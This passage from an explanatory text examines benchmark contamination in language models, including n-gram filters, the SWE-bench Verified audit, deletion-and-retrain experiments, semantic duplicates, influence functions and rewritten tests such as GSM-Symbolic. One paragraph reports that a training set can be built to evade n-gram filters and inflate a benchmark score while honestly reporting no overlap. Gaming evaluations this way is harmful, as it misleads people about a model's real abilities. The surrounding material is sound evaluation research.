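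For GPT-4, OpenAI switched to matching characters. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes removing all spaces and symbols, picking three random runs of 50 characters from each question, and counting the question as contaminated if any of the three occurs in the training data. According to the report, small differences in wording can hide a match, and nobody explicitly checked the much smaller collection of examples used in the last stage of training.

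Changing one word can hide a problem from both filters. "A chess club has 12 tables with 8 players at each. How many players are there?" has 16 words, and every run of 13 includes "tables". Without spaces and symbols, it has 61 characters, and every run of 50 includes "tables" too. Both filters would therefore miss a version in the training data that used "boards" instead. Some developers now allow matching runs to differ in up to four positions, which would catch this change but not a complete rewording.

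Xu and colleagues used their index to search for 24 benchmarks in several public collections of web text. They called a question dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character runs occurred in the collection. The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | The Pile (to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (to 2022) | Web crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
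| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty questions appeared with the correct answer in the same format as in the benchmark, and another 10.9% appeared without an answer. The share of dirty questions varies a great deal between collections. In the next crawl, for example, it was 33% for SQuAD. A low share in one collection is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on another, and companies rarely publish the data they use.

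AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, is close to Sutskever's example. Its 2024 problems could not have been in the two older collections, but three of the 30 were in the January 2025 crawl. The suspicion that a model's training data included the problem from a website would be easy to justify if the model was trained on that crawl, but impossible if it was trained only on the older text.

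### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The last row of the table suggests that programming benchmarks were almost free of contamination. In February 2026, however, OpenAI reported that widely used models had been trained on some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from bug reports in public software projects. A model receives a report and the code from before the repair, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. Companies had used the scores since 2024 to show how well their models could program.

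*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 was given the original repair and had 15 turns to test whether the other model could reproduce it. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the clearest cases. All three models could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem description, for some problems. Claude repeated a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced details of a description and its repair after receiving only the problem's identification number.

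This is good evidence that the models had trained on those problems, since programming skill wouldn't reveal what a number refers to. It is also consistent with Xu and colleagues finding a single dirty problem in 500, because they searched ordinary web pages for the text of the questions, while SWE-bench comes from public code repositories that many companies also use for training.

The effect of memory on the scores is harder to measure. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, and a model that can recall a repair when asked might not rely on it when fixing the bug. The best evidence comes from problems with faulty tests. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that one of its earlier models often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer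 could repair the bug correctly and still fail. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced the parameter the tests required. An experienced user of the software might have remembered this too, but the benchmark was supposed to measure programming ability rather than this kind of knowledge.

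OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where its search had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

### Deleting text and training again

All of these searches rest on the idea that a model could have copied a text only if the text was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by deleting text and training a new model without it. They worked in four steps:

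1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and noted each case in which it produced the next 25 exactly. This gave 151,598 sequences of 50 tokens.
3. They deleted these sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left, and tested it on the same sequences.

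The researchers repeated the last two steps with stricter filters. The exact filter deleted a stretch of text only if all 50 tokens matched. The strictest filter deleted a stretch if it shared five consecutive tokens with any of the sequences.

| Shortest match that led to deletion | Training data kept | Sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
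| 20 tokens | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 tokens | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| 5 tokens | 69.1% | 1.1% |

After exact filtering, the new model could still complete about 40% of the sequences word for word, although none of them was in its training data. Model size made little difference. The rate was 48% for the smallest model (304 million parameters) and 41% for the largest (2.8 billion).

Near-duplicates explain much of this. One of the deleted sequences came from the Sixth Amendment to the United States Constitution, and the training data still contained other copies, including one with "where in" for "wherein" and one with different capitalisation. Other sequences came from templates. An advertisement for custom essays appeared on many pages with a different essay title each time, so deleting one version left the rest. Liu and colleagues searched for close neighbours of six randomly chosen sequences and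 found some for all six. The sample was small because the searches took a lot of computation, but many of the other sequences they print also look like templates.

The stricter filters removed most of these copies but left shorter overlaps. A 20-token filter keeps a text that shares 19 consecutive tokens with a deleted sequence, and a model may be able to join several such pieces. With the strictest filter, most of the surviving sequences were predictable patterns, such as the alphabet, the ten times table or a list of exam questions numbered (a), (b), (c). Anyone who sees "10 x 1 = 10, 10 x 2 = 20" can continue it without having memorised that particular page. (This filter also removed almost a third of the training data, so the last two rows of the table are not strictly comparable.)

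One sequence that survived the strictest filter was a numbered list of American presidents with their terms of office. The model had to continue it with Thomas Jefferson and James Madison and the correct years. It could infer the numbering from the pattern, but not the names and dates, which it had presumably learned from text in other formats. This is a modest kind of generalisation, since the model put known facts into a new arrangement.

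Liu and colleagues report that they found no creative generalisation, by which they mean anything beyond reconstructing similar texts or continuing recognisable patterns. Their method could hardly have found any, because the model succeeded only if it reproduced 25 tokens exactly as someone else had written them, and an original continuation would have counted as a failure. The 40% figure applies only to sequences that the first model had already memorised, which were often boilerplate from the top of a web page.

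Even so, the experiment shows that a search for exact wording can mislead in both directions. A model may produce a sequence that is absent from its training data by piecing together near-copies, which is much closer to memorisation than to what people usually mean by generalisation. It may also reproduce a sequence exactly without having been trained on it, by continuing a pattern.

Outsiders can't search a company's training data, so they often have to infer what it contains from the text a model reproduces. Hallinan and colleagues do this by giving a model the beginning of a document, collecting many continuations and measuring how closely they match the original. They assume that a model is unlikely to accurately reproduce a document that was not in its training data. This is reasonable for a distinctive page of a novel, but not for the ten times table. The repairs that OpenAI recovered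 from SWE-bench Verified are more like the page of a novel, especially where a model was given only a number.

Liu and colleagues also showed that people can build datasets to defeat n-gram searches. A model trained on such a dataset learns to reproduce a chosen text, even though the dataset contains no long run of tokens from that text. Larger models were generally better at this. A developer trying to inflate a benchmark score could therefore train on a dataset built this way from the test questions and still truthfully report that an n-gram filter had found no overlap.

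## Searching training data for the same problem in other words

The critics in Sutskever's example object that a model may have memorised ideas from an internet forum. A forum post can reveal the idea behind a problem without sharing any of its wording, so a search for copied text could easily miss it. To test the objection, researchers have to find training items that contain the same problem and then measure how much they raise a model's score. Spiesberger and colleagues attempted both with Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public.

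### Finding duplicates by meaning

They first used an embedding model, a neural network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers, much as Bengio and colleagues' network did for single words. Texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual measure of how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a* drawn as an arrow. The lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so their similarity is 1, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have a similarity of 0.

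The researchers embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and compared them with four benchmarks:

- MBPP, short Python exercises for beginners
- CodeForces, problems from programming competitions
- MuSR, long murder mysteries with two suspects
- ZebraLogic, logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid

Two texts can be about the same topic without posing the same problem, so for each test item in MBPP and CodeForces, a language model (Gemini 3 Flash) judged 100 close matches from each of five collections of training data. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs it accepted. A pair counted as a semantic duplicate if the training item posed the same task or a more general one, or supplied the insight needed to solve the test problem.

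One pair from CodeForces, slightly shortened, looks like this:

- **Test problem:** A list contains each whole number from 1 to *n* once, in any order. Count the pairs of positions *i* and *j* for which the product of the two numbers there is divisible by *i* × *j*.
- **Training problem:** Chef has a list of positive whole numbers. Count the pairs of positions *i* and *j* for which the product of the two numbers there is divisible by *i* × *j*.

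For the list 3, 1, 2, the answer to both problems is 1. Only the first and third numbers qualify, because 3 × 2 is divisible by 1 × 3. The training problem allows more kinds of list, so a correct program for it also gives correct answers to the test problem. But the test lists can be five times as long, so a program copied from the training data might be too slow to pass.

The search found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP exercise. It found none for MuSR and few semantic duplicates for ZebraLogic. However, one collection contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, an error the Olmo team has since corrected.

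Filters for copied text would have caught very few of the semantic duplicates. The most effective one, OpenAI's 50-character method for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of them and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These figures probably understate how well filters work on raw data, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data. Some developers now check for meaning as well. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact text, by similarity and by content. Such a comparison is much easier for 1,535 tasks than for a large part of the web.

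### How far to trust the 76% and the 100%

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task, but when the training problem was more general, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. They conclude that the true shares are higher than those they report.

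This doesn't quite follow for MBPP, because the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. At that rate, checking 100 unrelated pairs would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time (1 − 0.955¹⁰⁰). The second check should have removed many of these. Also, about 90% of the MBPP exercises had a duplicate as their closest match, so the true share of exercises with a duplicate must be high even if it isn't 100%. On CodeForces, the judge never accepted an unrelated pair.

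What the researchers counted as a duplicate matters more. They sorted a large sample of the pairs by how the two problems were related.

| Relation of training problem to test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same problem, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same problem, almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
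| Other, such as a translation | 3.5% | 13.0% |

Most of the CodeForces duplicates are therefore different problems with the same method of solution, rather than the same problem in other words. The connection can take some thought to see. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest excess of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string such as 11000010001. Its match in the training data asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same procedure solves both, once the solver thinks to count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1.

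### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on copies or rewritten versions of one half. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked solutions for the training items. The researchers then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a control benchmark, which was a different test of a related skill. The table gives accuracy in per cent. For MuSR, it shows results for the most heavily altered duplicates, and for ZebraLogic, it shows results for the reworded ones.

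| Benchmark and control | Training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, TrueDetective | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, ARC-Challenge | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP, HumanEval | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
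| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by over 20 points on both halves, so the model can't simply have stored the answers. It seems to have learned how to solve this kind of mystery. The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. In a shorter training run on exact copies, accuracy reached 87.1% with solutions by Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

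On MBPP, training on exact copies of exercises helped almost only on those exercises, while training on rewritten copies also helped on the unseen half. On ZebraLogic, rewording the puzzles made little difference, but accuracy fell to about 28% on both halves when the researchers also shuffled the clues and changed the categories. Many of the "unseen" ZebraLogic puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's training data.

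The training items and the unseen half were different examples from the same source, so gains on the unseen half count as generalisation under the new-sample standard. Spiesberger and colleagues use the word in this sense. They call the generalisation shallow because the gains on MuSR and ZebraLogic did not extend to the control benchmarks.

The evidence that the generalisation is shallow is weaker than the evidence for the gains. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that control may have been too hard to show an improvement. Another control, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions, which have little to do with the logic grids it was paired with. The most similar benchmark and control are MBPP and HumanEval, both sets of Python exercises, and the semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge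 these weaknesses and call their flat control scores only weak evidence against transfer.

They also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training items most similar to each benchmark, which didn't substantially improve scores. They conclude that duplicates, and not just similar topics, cause the gains. This comparison is not very informative for MuSR, because nothing in the searched data resembled a MuSR mystery.

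### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates their effect, so the researchers estimated how common duplicates are in practice. Among the 0.1% of training items most similar to an MBPP exercise, about 40% were duplicates. This means that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate any given exercise.

They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. The table shows accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

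| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference to Olmo 3's score on unseen items.

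After training on exact copies, Qwen3 scored 99.2% on the seen half and 65.6% on the unseen half, so it had memorised a great deal. After training on semantic duplicates, it scored 73.6% on the seen half and 68.9% on the unseen half. *Data Contamination* (2022), by Magar and Schwartz, measured how much a model exploits contamination by the difference between its scores on seen and unseen items. By that measure, the semantic duplicates would have had an effect of less than 5 points, even though they raised the score on unseen items by almost 10.

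The rate is higher than "realistic" suggests, however. It comes from beginners' exercises, which programming websites repeat very often. The search found no natural duplicates for MuSR and typically only a few for each CodeForces problem. The duplicates also made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, because the researchers added them for all 125 items at once. But companies now often train on text that other models have reworded, so their data may contain more semantic duplicates than Olmo 3's. All three models are small by current standards, and larger ones may respond differently.

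The study found that training data often contain the method for solving competition problems. None of its fine-tuning experiments used CodeForces, so it does not show how much this raises a model's score on such problems.

### Training on the test task

A model can also get better at a benchmark by training on the same type of question, even if no training question duplicates a test item. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. If a benchmark has multiple-choice questions about law, training on those questions is contamination, but training on thousands of multiple-choice questions about chemistry is only training on the test task.

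They compared 56 models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GSM8K, the set of school mathematics questions. With the same amount of training computation, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to about half a point on each test, which could be due to chance.

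To find out whether contamination could explain the newer models' original lead, the researchers changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored by checking which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer models were no better than older ones. When the same questions listed answer options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the continuation format cut their lead from about 7 points to less than 1. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple-choice questions is a better explanation than contamination.

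This is good evidence that much of the progress on MMLU came from models getting better at answering multiple-choice questions. The GSM8K result is more ambiguous. GSM8K is supposed to measure the ability to solve school mathematics problems, so a model that learned to solve them from practice problems has gained a real skill. The fine-tuning shows that older models could acquire this skill with little training, which doesn't mean that newer models lacked it.

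*Task Contamination* (2023) treated this kind of practice as a form of contamination. It reported, for example, that the small fine-tuning dataset of the chatbot Vicuna contained 33 examples of a task it was later tested on. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not consider such practice cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban this training, and it became normal for athletes. They likewise propose giving every model the same practice before comparing scores. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) also distinguishes related tasks from leaked test items when checking its own training data.

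### Tracing an answer to training documents

Finding a duplicate in the training data doesn't show that a model relied on it. Ideally, researchers would delete the document, train the model again and see whether its answer changed, but they can't do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

1. For a given question and answer, calculate how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change its loss on the answer. This list of numbers is the gradient, *g*(answer).
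2. Calculate the same list for a training document, *g*(document).
3. Combine the two lists into a score for the document:

influence = *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(document)

4. Repeat the calculation for every document and rank them by score.

Without *H*⁻¹, the score is high when training on the document would change the parameters in the same way as training on the answer. In a toy model with two parameters, if the answer has gradient (2, 1), a document with gradient (2, 1) scores 5 and one with gradient (1, −2) scores 0. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the effect of changing one parameter depends on the others. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* has 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

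In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare how models answer factual and mathematical questions. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million documents from their training data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as how tall the highest mountain is, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. To check the method, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller set of fine-tuning data and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell much more than when they removed random documents.

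For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even when they counted answers to separate steps in different documents. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, though, a search of the training data found an intermediate answer in documents outside the top 500.

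The influential documents for mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. For a slope, the method is

slope = (*y*₂ − *y*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

Documents that gave this method as a formula or a computer program were among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. This pattern was mostly absent among factual questions and among questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. Similar wording therefore can't explain most of the pattern, though the formatting of the steps explained some of it.

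Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine methods from many documents instead of retrieving answers. The main weakness is that they ranked only a sample of the training data, about 2.5 billion tokens. A rare document outside the sample could contain the answer and matter more than any they examined, though they consider this unlikely because the top documents were obviously relevant and the sums were simple. They also expected reasoning to draw on a wider range of documents than factual recall, but with the larger model, the top few documents accounted for a larger share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. They suggest that this may be noise, or that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it.

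No one seems to have directly replicated the study by Ruis and colleagues. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning data, which they had left out, and found that difficult mathematics and programming examples most influenced mathematical reasoning. This agrees with their finding that code helps with mathematics, but doesn't test whether models retrieve answers. A replication would be easier with an open model such as OLMo 2, for which *LUMOS* (2026) has already assembled factual and reasoning questions, sorted by whether the training data contain them.

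Experiments that add documents to the training data avoid the approximations of influence functions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09% of a model's pretraining data with artificial mathematics problems. The model then solved problems more complex than any of these, including one that required 11 steps, so it can't have retrieved whole solutions. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used data less like the final task. It first trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms. These data contain no facts about the world that a model could retrieve later, but the models still went on to learn language, code and informal mathematics faster.

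### Whether learning a method is memorisation

Suppose a model's training data contain a puzzle that asks how many games a knockout tournament with 64 tennis players needs, along with the explanation that each game eliminates exactly one player. The model then correctly answers 95 for a tournament with 96 chess players. It can't have copied 95 from the tennis puzzle, but it could have reused the explanation instead of deriving it.

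This could be called memorisation because the trick was the only hard part, and the model then only had to subtract 1 from 96. If the tennis page was the only one that explained the trick, and the model would have failed without it, the answer has a high memorisation value in Feldman's sense, even though the page used different numbers.

The case against calling this memorisation is that a method works for any number of players, not just the number in a stored answer. Nobody says that a pupil who learned the slope formula from a textbook has memorised the slope of a line she has never seen. People also prepare for competitions by studying old problems, and a contestant who sees that a familiar method solves an unfamiliar problem gets full marks. Seeing this can be difficult, as in the exercise about 0s and 1s.

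The second case is stronger when many documents teach the method and the model can use it on varied problems, as with the slope formula. "Memorisation" then no longer describes what the model has learned, because its success doesn't depend on any particular example. But if the training data contain a close match that supplies the solution, the model has met at most the new-sample standard, not the new-problem standard. Sutskever's critic could therefore be wrong that the model memorised the answer, and still be right that its score is poor evidence that it can find new ideas.

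Spiesberger and colleagues mention the objection that developers could try to include every common task in the training data, so that shallow generalisation would be enough for most purposes. They call this objection valid, but say that researchers who take this approach should state explicitly that they are departing from the assumptions behind held-out testing. They add that even perfect interpolation between training examples may not be equivalent in practice to generalising out of distribution.

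The most direct test for a particular competition problem would be to delete every document that supplies the method and retrain the model, as Liu and colleagues did with copied text. Finding all of those documents would be difficult, because embedding search misses some and judges disagree about what counts as the same method. The deletion might also remove most of what the model could have learned about that area of mathematics, in which case its failure on the problem would not show that it had depended on a particular forum post.

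## Rewritten, new and unfamiliar test problems

Changing a test is much easier than removing documents from the training data and retraining the model. If a model solves an old problem but fails on an altered version, its success may have depended on having seen the old one. Researchers have made changes ranging from swapping the numbers in a school exercise to inventing new games. Larger changes make it harder to succeed by recall, but they are also more likely to make the problems harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation. A high score on a changed test is therefore easier to interpret than a drop in score.

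### New problems in the style of GSM8K

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so many models have probably trained on its test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured how much this had inflated scores by commissioning GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style. Here is one problem from each set, slightly reworded:

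- GSM8K: James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. How many pages does he write in a year? (624)
- GSM1k: Lee buys 6 shares at $40 each and wants to make $24 in total. At what price should he sell each share? ($44)

People wrote the new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and then wrote others that took a given number of steps to solve. The researchers dropped a problem if a second person got a different answer. They dropped more so that the remaining answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

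The old GSM8K problems and the new GSM1k problems seem to be equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another group had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k, whatever their size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models did about equally well on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of the questions, though the correlation was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved over half of the new problems.

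Leading models may have avoided a drop because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because a model that can already solve such problems gains nothing from having seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single company.

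GSM1k is a new sample from nearly the same source as GSM8K, much like the photographs that Recht and colleagues collected for ImageNet. A model can't have earned a high score by memorising the answers, since the test questions hadn't been published. It could still have trained on thousands of similar exercises, so GSM1k tests generalisation to new samples but not to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

### New numbers in old problems

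Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, altered the old problems themselves. They took 100 GSM8K test questions, turned the names and numbers into variables, and generated 50 versions of each question. One question is about a collection of toys. The altered version below uses numbers that its template allows:

- Original: There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. How many balls are in the tube? (14)
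- Altered: There are 74 building blocks, 52 stuffed animals and 37 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 290 toys. How many balls are in the tube? (127)

They also made versions with extra conditions and versions with an irrelevant remark. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
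|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues took these results as evidence that language models try to copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They pointed out that most models did worse when only names and numbers changed, and that scores varied noticeably between the 50 versions of the test.

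Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that chance would produce much of this. If a model has a probability *p* of answering each of *N* questions correctly, its number of correct answers varies from one set of questions to the next with a standard deviation of

√(*N* · *p* · (1 − *p*))

For Phi-3.5-mini, with *N* = 100 and *p* = 0.821, this gives an expected standard deviation of about 3.8. The observed standard deviation across the 50 versions was 3.4, so the scores varied no more than one should expect from a model that makes occasional mistakes. The score on the original questions is also uncertain because it comes from a single set of 100. For a model that gets 88 right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 5.9 points could be due to chance.

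Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found that three did significantly worse on the altered questions and one did significantly better. Two of these four results may come from clerical errors in the original study. That study reports exactly the same score and standard deviation on the altered questions for two differently trained versions of Gemma 7B, although one did far better on the original questions. It does the same for two versions of Llama 3 8B.

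The evidence of a drop was somewhat stronger for the models as a group. Across seven models, each from a different family, chance alone would have produced such a consistent difference about 5% of the time using the largest model in each family and 8% using the smallest.

The altered questions were probably also harder. In the toy question, the template required a total between 100 and 500, so it could not generate the original total of 62. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in addition and used those rates to estimate the effect of the larger numbers on this question. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point difference is almost as large as the model's whole drop in accuracy. For Llama 3, it was only 0.8 points.

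Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the altered questions contain larger numbers overall. They ran 20 of the models again and used a statistical method that allows some questions to be harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models. After they corrected for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant for only half of those. (They did not correct these counts for testing 20 models, so one of the eight could easily be a false alarm.)

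They also had the eight models write a short program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic and the size of the numbers no longer mattered. Phi-2's drop disappeared, so it had apparently understood the altered problems but made arithmetic mistakes. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from the training data. But these two models' drops were no longer significant when the researchers reworded the worked examples that came before each question, so sensitivity to the prompt may have contributed.

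In reply to the statistical criticism, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they don't think extensive testing would add much to their main argument. This is a weak reply, because the argument starts from the claim that scores fell. But the critics have not shown that there was no drop, because a statistical test with only 100 original questions can miss a real drop of several points.

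A high score on problems with altered numbers is much clearer evidence of generalisation, because the answers change with the numbers and GPT-4o could not have memorised them. It could still have learned each problem's method from a semantic duplicate in its training data, so a high score does not show that it can solve problems that are new to it.

### Extra conditions and irrelevant remarks

Adding conditions to a problem changes it more than replacing its numbers does. One altered question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. The hardest version lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and adds a 25% discount on bills over $10. The call then costs $24 ($6 + $7.50 + $10.50) before the discount and $18 after it.

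Most models did much worse on these questions, but they also had to do more calculations, each of which could go wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete three steps 86% of the time and six steps 74% of the time, so the drop alone is not evidence of memorisation. The model o1-preview did about as well with two extra conditions as with none, which is more informative because a stored solution to the original problem would not have given it the right answer.

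Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems caused the largest drops in accuracy. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on these questions, so the statistical objections don't apply here.

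*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the models were wrong to use the remarks. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant remarks, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for the post. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse on these. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the remarks were truly irrelevant and accepted only 117 of 945. One rejected remark said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers, which would change his total. On the questions with accepted remarks, none of the three models did significantly worse than without a remark.

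This is good evidence that ambiguous wording caused much of the effect, at least for these models. But a language model chose the questions, and it may have rejected the remarks that tend to mislead language models. Most people would presumably include small kiwis when counting kiwis. With only 117 questions, the comparison could also miss a drop of a few points. The original study also tested GPT-4o, so that model's result can't be due to progress since 2024. A better check would give the original questions to both models and people.

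### Changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, changed the rules instead of the numbers. It treats a task as a function of an input *x* and a set of assumptions *w* about the world:

answer = *f*(*x*, *w*)

Wu and colleagues kept the input *x* and replaced the assumptions *w* with an unusual alternative, whereas ordinary tests vary *x* and keep *w* fixed. They call the result a counterfactual task. For example, they asked models to add in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, the last digits add up to twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1, which gives 63.

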